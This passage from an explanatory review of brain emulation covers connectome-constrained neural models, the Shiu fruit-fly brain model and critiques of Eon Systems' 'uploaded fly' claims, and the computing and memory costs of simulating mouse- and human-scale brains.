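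This partly helps anyone who wants machine intelligence rather than a copy of a particular person, because a generic mind needs only one combination that works, and there may be many. But a brain has to do far more than produce one rhythm. The real ganglion produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a circuit to produce all of them could rule out many of their solutions. In a large network, where many circuits have to work together, the working combinations could be a tiny fraction of all those possible.

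### How many neurons a model needs

Modellers narrow the possibilities much further when they use both recordings and wiring. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" represented the brain. The "student" had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest.

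The connectome was often insufficient by itself, as Beiran explains in a talk on the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. After training on a small number of recorded neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. Two of the teacher networks used real fly connectomes, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

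The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. A fly's sense of direction is a simple case because mainly the angle varies. If a million neurons only tracked an angle, recording a few of them might be enough to fit a model of them all.

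This would help greatly with mammals, where researchers can record only a small share of the brain. However, nobody knows the dimensionality of a whole human brain's activity over a lifetime of different tasks, and it could be very high. The student also had the right wiring and the right kind of equations, and its teacher had no neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues had no such guarantee when they fitted their model to the worm, and it did badly even though they had data on most of the neurons in the head.

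### Whether builders need to understand what they copy

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that builders could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. His *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) responds to the writer Tim Lee, who had argued that engineers can emulate a computer only because its designers specified which details matter. Brains have no such specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small errors could grow as they do in weather forecasts.

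Hanson replied that evolution is a designer of sorts, and that brains differ from weather because their function is to process signals. Any physical signal processor has far more moving parts than signals. The processor wouldn't work reliably if all those parts could disturb the signals, so evolution must have isolated the signals from most of the cell's other processes. A copy then needs only the variables that carry signals and the rules by which they change. As evidence, he cited the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, which work without simulating the ear's physics. He also noted that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most jobs, even though the drugs interfere with neurotransmitters.

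Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that finding the right variables would require understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson answered that builders would need only a decent model of each type of cell. The artificial ear doesn't really settle the disagreement, because its engineers knew what an ear is for, so it shows only that people can replace an organ whose function they understand.

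The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes addresses the same problem in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He agrees with Hanson's side that the first step is to get a human connectome. But he expects that a model built cell by cell would fail to behave like a brain, and that its builders would not know which missing detail caused the failure.

His opening example is the release of milk. In rats, about 9,000 neurons in the hypothalamus make the hormone oxytocin. They normally fire one to three spikes a second, out of sync with one another. When pups suckle, the cells all fire a burst together every five minutes or so, which sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood and makes the milk flow. For years researchers couldn't work out how the cells synchronized their bursts, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them.

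Rossoni, Feng and colleagues built a model that reproduces the bursts in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (2008). The cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, which normally receive signals. Dendrites from several cells lie together in bundles, and oxytocin released in a bundle makes all those cells easier to excite, so they fire more and release more. Each cell has dendrites in two bundles, which lets the burst spread. Cells also release endocannabinoids, which reduce their incoming signals. Each burst depletes the oxytocin available for release, and suckling gradually makes more available for the next one. The model had 48 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 12 bundles. It produced bursts about every four minutes, and only when the suckling signal was on.

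A list of synapses would have missed this mechanism, and so would tests on single neurons. Tissue kept alive in a dish has never fully reproduced the bursts. According to Byrnes, who draws on a book by Gareth Leng, one of the scientists behind the model, the explanation took decades, even though the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to explain and tuned the model to match it. (The evidence is still narrower than one might like. *Beyond lactation*, a 2026 review, knows of no recordings that combine these neurons' activity with milk pressure except in anaesthetised rats.)

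Still, the finished model is quite simple. It tracks each cell's voltage, firing threshold and store of oxytocin, along with the local level of endocannabinoids, and leaves out nearly everything else in the cell. This fits Hanson's argument. But the example also counts against him, because studying each type of cell separately would probably not have revealed which variables to include.

Byrnes's other main example concerns memory over hours. A rat that drinks something new and later becomes sick learns to avoid the taste. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) gave rats a saccharin solution and made them ill between 1 and 20 hours later. The rats learned the aversion at delays of up to 8 hours, most strongly at 3 hours or less, but not at 20. Byrnes adds that no aversion forms if the sickness comes within minutes, but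 this experiment can't support that because its shortest delay was an hour.

The brain must keep a record of the taste until the sickness arrives. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found that the new taste chemically altered an enzyme in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. The change was present from half an hour to 3 hours afterwards and was gone by 5 hours. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink weakened learning, even when the sickness came 5 hours later. Blocking it after 4 hours had no effect. The enzyme therefore seems to help form the longer memory but not maintain it, and it is unclear what does.

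These cells would baffle an experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the past few seconds. In Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the state x(t) has to include chemistry that changes over hours. Byrnes admits that an emulation could do useful work without taste aversion, but he worries that ordinary thought depends on similar processes. He suspects, for instance, that people find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last had yesterday, but he couldn't find the study he half-remembered on the mechanism.

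Byrnes and Hanson both accept that some chemistry matters. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson writes that most people who expect emulation to work also expect scans to need "substantial chemical, in addition to spatial, resolution". The two disagree about whether modelling the cell types is easier than understanding the circuits. Byrnes thinks there may be as many peculiar types of cell and synapse as there are circuits to explain. For example, one synapse in the thalamus joins three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. He also argues that the brain can't have more than a few thousand functional parts, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the entire body. This upper limit is loose, but it gives a reason to think reverse engineering might be feasible.

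If Byrnes is right, the work of understanding the brain could make copying it unnecessary for machine intelligence. In an earlier essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he points out that the stomatogastric ganglion is extremely complicated inside but only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can write in a single line of code. Hanson doesn't need a perfect copy either. He wants emulations that can replace human workers, and thinks the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would do.

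### Learning the rules in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way round the shortage of mammalian recordings. Researchers would collect wiring, protein labels, recordings and data from stimulation experiments in the same small animals, then train a model to use a neuron's structure and proteins to predict how it behaves. They could then apply the model to a labelled mouse or human connectome. The proposal also partly answers Byrnes, because builders would still not need to understand the circuits.

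Research on flies gives some reason for optimism. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) predicted the activity of neurons from their wiring and the task they perform, and simple models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. So the poor fit in the worm may not be typical. The worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses, and Randi and colleagues suggest that its tiny body may suit neuropeptides that spread by diffusion. In a larger brain those signals might be slower or weaker, which would make the wiring a better guide. But the oxytocin cells, which are in a mammal, also coordinate through neuropeptides that spread by diffusion.

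Nobody has yet fully worked out how neurons' structure determines their function, even in the worm. In 2023, researchers proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to learn how each one responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no published plan for funding it.

Larval zebrafish may be a better guide to mammalian neurons, since their neurons use spikes and microscopes can already record activity across most of the brain. They have no neocortex, though, so some mammalian cell types will have no close match. A mapping based on proteins might carry over better than one based on cell types, because similar ion channels may behave similarly in different species. OpenWorm's modellers assumed this when they used channel measurements from other animals.

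The lobster results suggest a further difficulty, because Prinz and colleagues found that a circuit's output depends on the combination of its properties. If neurons and synapses are matched differently in each animal, a model that gives every neuron the average values for its type might not work. The mapping would have to record each neuron's individual properties, or the builders would have to tune the finished network to match behaviour.

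The most direct check would be to learn the mapping from structure to function in one species and use it to predict recordings from another. The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex has both wiring and recordings, so researchers could test predictions against it. But its electron microscope images show few of the protein details that the mapping would use, so a full test needs a new mammalian sample with recordings, protein labels and a wiring map.

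## The fruit fly model and its simulated body

The fruit fly has the largest brain with a finished connectome, and researchers have simulated it using about the simplest spiking neurons available. The resulting models leave out neuropeptides, electrical junctions and most of the differences between cells, so they test how much of a fly brain's activity they can reproduce from wiring and little else. In March 2026 a startup connected one of these models to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

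### One model neuron, step by step

The main fly model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which represents the signals currently reaching it. Between spikes the two change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

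Time is in milliseconds, and v and g are in millivolts. With no input, the voltage v leaks back to its resting value of −52. Any input fades within several milliseconds. If v passes −45, the neuron spikes. The program then resets v to −52 and g to zero, and holds them there for 2.2 milliseconds. Each downstream neuron receives the signal 1.8 milliseconds after the spike. For each synapse from the spiking neuron, the downstream neuron's g rises by 0.275, or falls by 0.275 if the spiking neuron is inhibitory.

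Suppose that spikes arrive at 200 excitatory synapses on a resting neuron at the same moment. Its g jumps to 200 × 0.275 = 55. In steps of one millisecond, each step adds (g − (v + 52))/20 to the voltage and then removes a fifth of g:

| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.58 |

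The neuron fires at the fourth step. With only 100 synapses, the voltage would peak at around −47.5 and decay without a spike. A resting neuron needs simultaneous input from about 160 synapses, so it usually fires only when several upstream cells fire close together or one fires rapidly.

### Testing the model on feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues made one such neuron for each of the 127,400 proofread neurons in the version of the FlyWire map they used. (Later accounts usually give about 140,000, the count in the finished map.) Every neuron has the same properties. The number of synapses in each connection comes from the map, and software that predicts each cell's neurotransmitter determines whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. No neurons fire until the researchers stimulate some of them.

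The strength of a single synapse was the model's only free parameter, since all the other values came from earlier work on flies. The researchers set it using a feeding reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. They chose 0.275 millivolts because it made MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. The link from sugar to MN9 was therefore partly fitted. But it also depended on the wiring, because when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

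The better evidence comes from predictions of results that the team didn't use to fit the model. In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the model and then with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, 4 had an effect.

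Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low salt. The model also predicted, unexpectedly, that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated them in real flies and saw the same pattern.

To study grooming, the researchers stimulated the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons. The model identified the same few cell types that earlier experiments had identified as the antennal grooming circuit. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one cell in this circuit with similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78), but in the model only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from flies showed the same difference. The model suggests that the second group also excites three inhibitory cells that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

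### What the 91% figure measures

Eon Systems, the startup behind the virtual fly, drew on this work. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". He gave no source for the number, but it matches one in the paper by Shiu and colleagues, who compared 164 of the brain model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% agreed. Typical predictions were that a cell type would respond to sugar, or that activating it would extend the proboscis. The figure measures the accuracy of predictions about two small circuits in a model without a body, not the share of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces.

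The test of 106 cell types also inflates the model's overall accuracy, because most of those types had no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%, compared with 95% for the model. Without that test, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84%.

Gizmodo, citing Eon, reported that the virtual neurons' firing matches that of a real fly brain with 95% accuracy. This figure may be a garbled version of the model's score on the 106 cell types. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

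Some of the model's errors result from what it leaves out. Activating the cell type Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a cell that itself inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model that second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed to predict the role of another cell type, Usnea. Disrupting a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides impaired feeding much as silencing Usnea did, so Usnea probably relies on signals that the model lacks.

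The model's results also depend heavily on which synapses excite and which inhibit. Glutamate can do either in flies, but the model assumes that it always inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

### Training a model of fly vision

Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to modeling the fly's motion-detecting system. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome determines which neurons connect and through how many synapses, leaving 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. To find these values, the team showed the model video clips and adjusted them until a small added network could read the direction of movement from the model's activity. The training used no recordings of neurons.

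Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared their predictions with results from 26 published studies. Neurons in the fly's visual system respond either to light getting brighter or to it getting darker, and the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors.

The model needed both the real wiring and the training to predict neural activity well. When it had the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, it still predicted the preference for light or dark, but did poorly on the direction of motion. It also predicted neural activity poorly when it was trained with only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect.

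Even with both, the training didn't produce a single solution. One motion detector, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. In some of the 50 versions of the model it preferred upward movement, in others downward, and in others neither. The versions with the correct preference performed slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. The lobster circuits posed a more severe form of this problem, because several sets of cell properties worked equally well. Here a recording from T4c would be enough to rule out the wrong versions, and in the remaining versions two types of cell that feed into T4c would also behave correctly. But the method needs a well-defined task, which would be hard to specify for much of a brain.

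### Eon's virtual fly

Eon joined these two brain models to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then carries on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
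2. The model of Shiu and colleagues calculates how the brain responds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Two called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next. The walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies.

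Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly a stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much a descending neuron's firing changes, for example, the fly's turning speed. Eon describes such choices as somewhat arbitrary. The vision model sends signals into the brain model, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they have little influence on what the fly does. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neural activity beside the fly in the video comes from this vision model. If so, the activity shown had little to do with the fly's behaviour.

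Eon also lists many features missing from the simulation. The neurons have no dendrites and no variety of ion channels. The simulated fly has no hormones, does not learn, and largely lacks internal states such as hunger. It uses a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon hasn't connected these to the body. The 15-millisecond step may also be too slow for some behaviours. Andregg adds that nobody scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that drive its muscles.

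The biggest omission is the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique of the demonstration, points out that about 15,000 neurons there turn commands from the brain into leg movements. In Eon's fly, the trained controllers produce those movements instead. A short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model, and the video would look much the same. The demonstration therefore adds little to the evidence Shiu and colleagues had already published, although it shows that the brain and body models can run together.

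Eon concedes much of this. In a technical post published two days after Andregg's announcement, it says the results don't prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, says that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the brain model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

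The 2025 survey's conditions for a minimal brain emulation offer a more precise test. The model that Shiu and colleagues published uses point neurons, a real connectome and the timescale of spikes. It includes a little over 90% of the brain's neurons, which meets the survey's first threshold but not the later one of 95%. Its diversity of cell types is doubtful, since its neurons differ only in their connections and signs. The model is therefore close to a minimal emulation of a fly's brain, but adding Eon's body and controllers doesn't bring it closer.

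### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body. One artificial network translated the fly's sensations into inputs for the worm neurons, and another translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The group left the worm network fixed and trained the other two by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the movements of real flies, and the simulated fly walked.

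A worm's wiring can't contain instructions for coordinating six legs, because worms have no legs. The artificial networks had learned to walk and needed only a varied enough signal from the worm neurons. Brunton's group argued that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. If the wrong brain can produce walking, walking is weak evidence that a brain model is right, at least when training has shaped the connection between brain and body.

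The group hadn't tested a random network, however, and the *eLife* reviewers asked them to. The reviewers also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the trained networks may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The result would then be less absurd, though the model still wouldn't be a copy of a fly.

The comparison with Eon is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and walking controllers trained by imitation. By either account, the walking came from training. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body like this might produce a walking fly. Outsiders couldn't easily check this because Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first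 full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time.

The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which uses the fly connectome as the structure of a trainable controller. The controller first learns to imitate an expert program, then improves through reinforcement learning. This training can compensate for wrong or irrelevant wiring.

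A stronger test would compare the real wiring with shuffled wiring. Researchers can give each neuron new partners while keeping its number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits. If the shuffled brain performs as well in the same body, the specific wiring isn't responsible for the behaviour. Ideally, no part of the link between brain and body should be trained, because training could hide the difference. Carboncopies would also check activity inside the model, such as whether it has the same internal compass as a real fly.

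### Running the brain and nerve cord together

New maps make it possible to include the nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues released the male map as a preprint in October 2025 (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*). Bates, Phelps and colleagues followed with a female map in June 2026 (*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*). The female map has about 156,000 neurons, which 155 proofreaders corrected over three and a half years. Its connections are still far from complete, because the team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses it detected.

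Bates and colleagues used the map to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. They found that the strongest influences on motor neurons mostly come from sensors in the same part of the body. Brain regions for learning and navigation have weaker and more widespread effects. Rachel Wilson, one of the project's leaders, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that these local loops probably drive most actions. The estimates come from anatomy and a simple mathematical model, so experiments may contradict them. But if they are right, a copy of the brain without the nerve cord leaves out much of what produces a fly's behaviour.

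Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, ran the shuffling test on walking. They simulated the leg circuits from two male connectomes, each with about 10,000 neurons, without training any connections. They stimulated a pair of descending neurons that start forward walking and measured motor neuron activity. Then they repeated this with at least 30 rewired versions of each connectome.

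Many of the rewired circuits produced a rhythm. In one connectome, 19 of 40 were more rhythmic than the original at their best settings, and in the other, 8 of 30 were. But the real circuits were better at coordinating opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while no rewired circuit scored above 0.15 in the first connectome or 0.09 in the second. In both real connectomes, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell, a pattern that none of the rewired versions had. Although even the real circuits' scores are modest, the comparison shows that rhythm is a poor test of a connectome model and that coordination is a better one.

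Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, came closest to repeating Eon's demonstration with proper controls. They ran the entire female map in the NeuroMechFly body, with neuron settings unchanged from Shiu and colleagues. Their simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas. The flies reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with shuffled wiring. When the researchers disconnected the senses and replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, the fly found about 2%.

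The real wiring matters in this model, but less than these results suggest. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The connectome mainly contributes one number for how attractive the odour is. This number comes from the output of the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells. In a separate arena with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring found an average of 0.10 of them. When the researchers fixed the number at roughly its normal value, the same flies found 2.55. The body model also supplies the pattern of steps, and the connectome adjusts only its size. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the connectome calculates the turn.

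They also tested learning, which Eon's fly lacked. A simulated punishment signal weakened some of the mushroom body's output synapses while the flies smelled an odour, and afterwards none of 20 flies approached it. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. This was because about two thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons fired whether or not there was a smell, whereas an odour activates only 5 to 10% of them in a real fly. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its strength brought the activity close to that range, and the flies then learned the connection. The researchers knew what level of activity to aim for only because others had recorded it in living flies.

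Minnick and colleagues also tested, without the simulated body, 15 pathways whose function in flies was already known, and 7 passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of their target's input synapses. The main escape neuron failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the map omits an electrical junction that also connects the two in real flies. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand. The steering neuron DNa01 works partly by reducing activity on one side of the body, but the model has no activity to reduce when it is at rest. Once the simulated fly had a steady input from its smell receptors, activating DNa01 on either side turned the fly in the correct direction.

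## Simulating brains the size of a mammal's

A single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can simulate a whole fly brain. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 600,000 times as many. Whether a computer can simulate brains that large depends partly on how detailed the model of each neuron is.

### What each kind of model neuron costs

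Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind in the fly model, takes 4 to 40 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per millisecond of simulated time. The Izhikevich model, another point neuron, adds a variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, which lets it produce bursts and other firing patterns that the simpler model can't. A coarse simulation of it takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond, but an accurate one can take hundreds or thousands.

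The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the ion channels that cause a spike. Its equations come from experiments on the giant axon of the squid:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage, I is the incoming current, and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g sets the maximum size of a current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels are open, which depends on the voltage. The spike's shape and threshold follow from the channels, unlike in an integrate-and-fire model. Simulating the model takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

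Multi-compartment models divide the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The effect of an input then depends on where it arrives on the dendrites, and a single branch can produce a local spike without the whole cell firing. More segments require more computation. Two to five may be enough to capture the main interactions between dendrites and cell body, but some models use hundreds or thousands.

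Molecular dynamics simulations model individual atoms. Most cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and the longest reach a few microseconds, which is less than a hundredth of the duration of one spike. Nobody can simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular simulations to help only indirectly, by supplying ion channel properties for coarser models.

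### The arithmetic for a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power and memory needed to simulate a brain at two levels of detail. The simpler version has integrate-and-fire neurons and simple synapses. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. For a mouse, they estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on the level of detail. Synapses account for much of the computation, since an integrate-and-fire neuron without its synapses needs at most 40,000 operations per second.

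Multiplying by the number of neurons gives:

| | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, in real time | 21 to 280 trillion | 26 to 344 quadrillion |
| Memory | 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to eight GPUs. Holding the human model would take about 4,500 to 9,000. The American supercomputer El Capitan can perform 1.74 quintillion operations per second, five times the upper estimate for simulating a human brain, and its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory are about twice the upper estimate of the memory needed.

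The figures in the human column are rough because they are based on the assumption that simulating a human neuron takes as much computing power as simulating a mouse neuron. The computing power needed depends largely on the number of synapses, and estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the more detailed human model would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 GPUs of an older type. That is well above what simple multiplication suggests.

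Both versions also leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. If a faithful copy needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, the computation required rises accordingly. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second depending on the level of detail, and nobody has shown which part of that range is right. The estimates also exclude the computation needed to fit a model to data before running it, which can be considerable.

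### Why memory and links set the limit

When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to find each of its synapses in memory and add a small amount to the receiving neuron's input. The addition takes almost no time, but the processors spend much of their time waiting for data because the receiving neurons are scattered across memory, many of them on other chips.

Faster processors don't help much with this. Over the past two decades, peak processor speed has grown 3-fold about every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to roughly 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

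In the largest run so far, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their program sustained 24.4 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the combined nominal peak of the 18,432 nodes it ran on (about 2.2 quintillion).

Communication between processes is also difficult. The model ran as 294,912 parallel processes, and on average each had to send spikes to about 19,000 others. The average message was only 357 bytes, but network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, so Feng and colleagues bundled messages that were going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, they also had the program send spikes while other calculations continued, as long as each spike arrived by the right step. These changes raised performance by 59% to 262% over the standard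 method.

To save memory, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. The same seed always produces the same synapses. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the model's wiring is random. No seed can regenerate a real connectome, so a copied brain would have to store its synapses. At 12 bytes each, enough for a target, a strength and a delay, 100 trillion synapses would take 1.2 petabytes.

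Another approach is to update synapses only when a spike arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the saving is smaller in dense, active networks. Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, work this way. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons but only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron.

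Other chips perform calculations inside memory. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports on one that its makers say can model complex brain structures in real time. The GPU in the headline is Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. A result for one chip also doesn't show how well thousands of them would communicate.

### The largest runs

The table lists the main simulations at or near mammalian scale. Its figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and the news site GeekWire.

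| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown, where reported | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, part of rat cortex (2024 release) | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Multi-compartment | – | Places where model axons and dendrites come close |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 times | Probabilities based on distance |
| Digital Twin Brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times | Human brain scans |
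| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | Up to 32 times | Cell-type and regional connection data |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | – | Human brain scans |

**Blue Brain** began in 2005 as a partnership between IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Its researchers had no connectome of the cortex, so they built one from rules. They placed 60 types of cell at the densities found in real tissue, using copies of neurons whose shapes other scientists had traced. They adjusted each cell's ion channels until it responded like cells recorded in a dish. Then they put synapses where an axon passed close to a dendrite, and removed some until the number matched measurements.

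The model's spontaneous activity and its response to a simulated whisker movement resembled those of living animals. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister and colleagues (2024) recreated five laboratory experiments, though they used two of them for calibration. They also had to use data from mice, from rats of other ages and from neighbouring parts of the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the whisker test doesn't match the model, which represents a part of the cortex outside the area that mainly handles whiskers.

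The human-scale models use much simpler neurons. Simulations have become much faster since the early attempts. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. The Digital Twin Brain has 46 times as many neurons and takes 65 to 119 seconds per simulated second on 14,012 GPUs, depending on how often the neurons fire. That is still slow for machine intelligence, since a one-minute conversation would take one to two hours. The model also averages only about 560 synapses per neuron, close to the figure that Schons considers five to ten times too low.

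The wiring in these models comes from scans that can't show individual neurons. CerebroSim divides the cortex into 18,432 small blocks, each with about 870,000 neurons. Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gives the probability that one block connects to another. The program then randomly selects which neurons connect, and draws the strengths and delays of their synapses from bell curves. The synapses don't change with experience, because Feng and colleagues judged the evidence too limited to set rules for plasticity across a whole brain.

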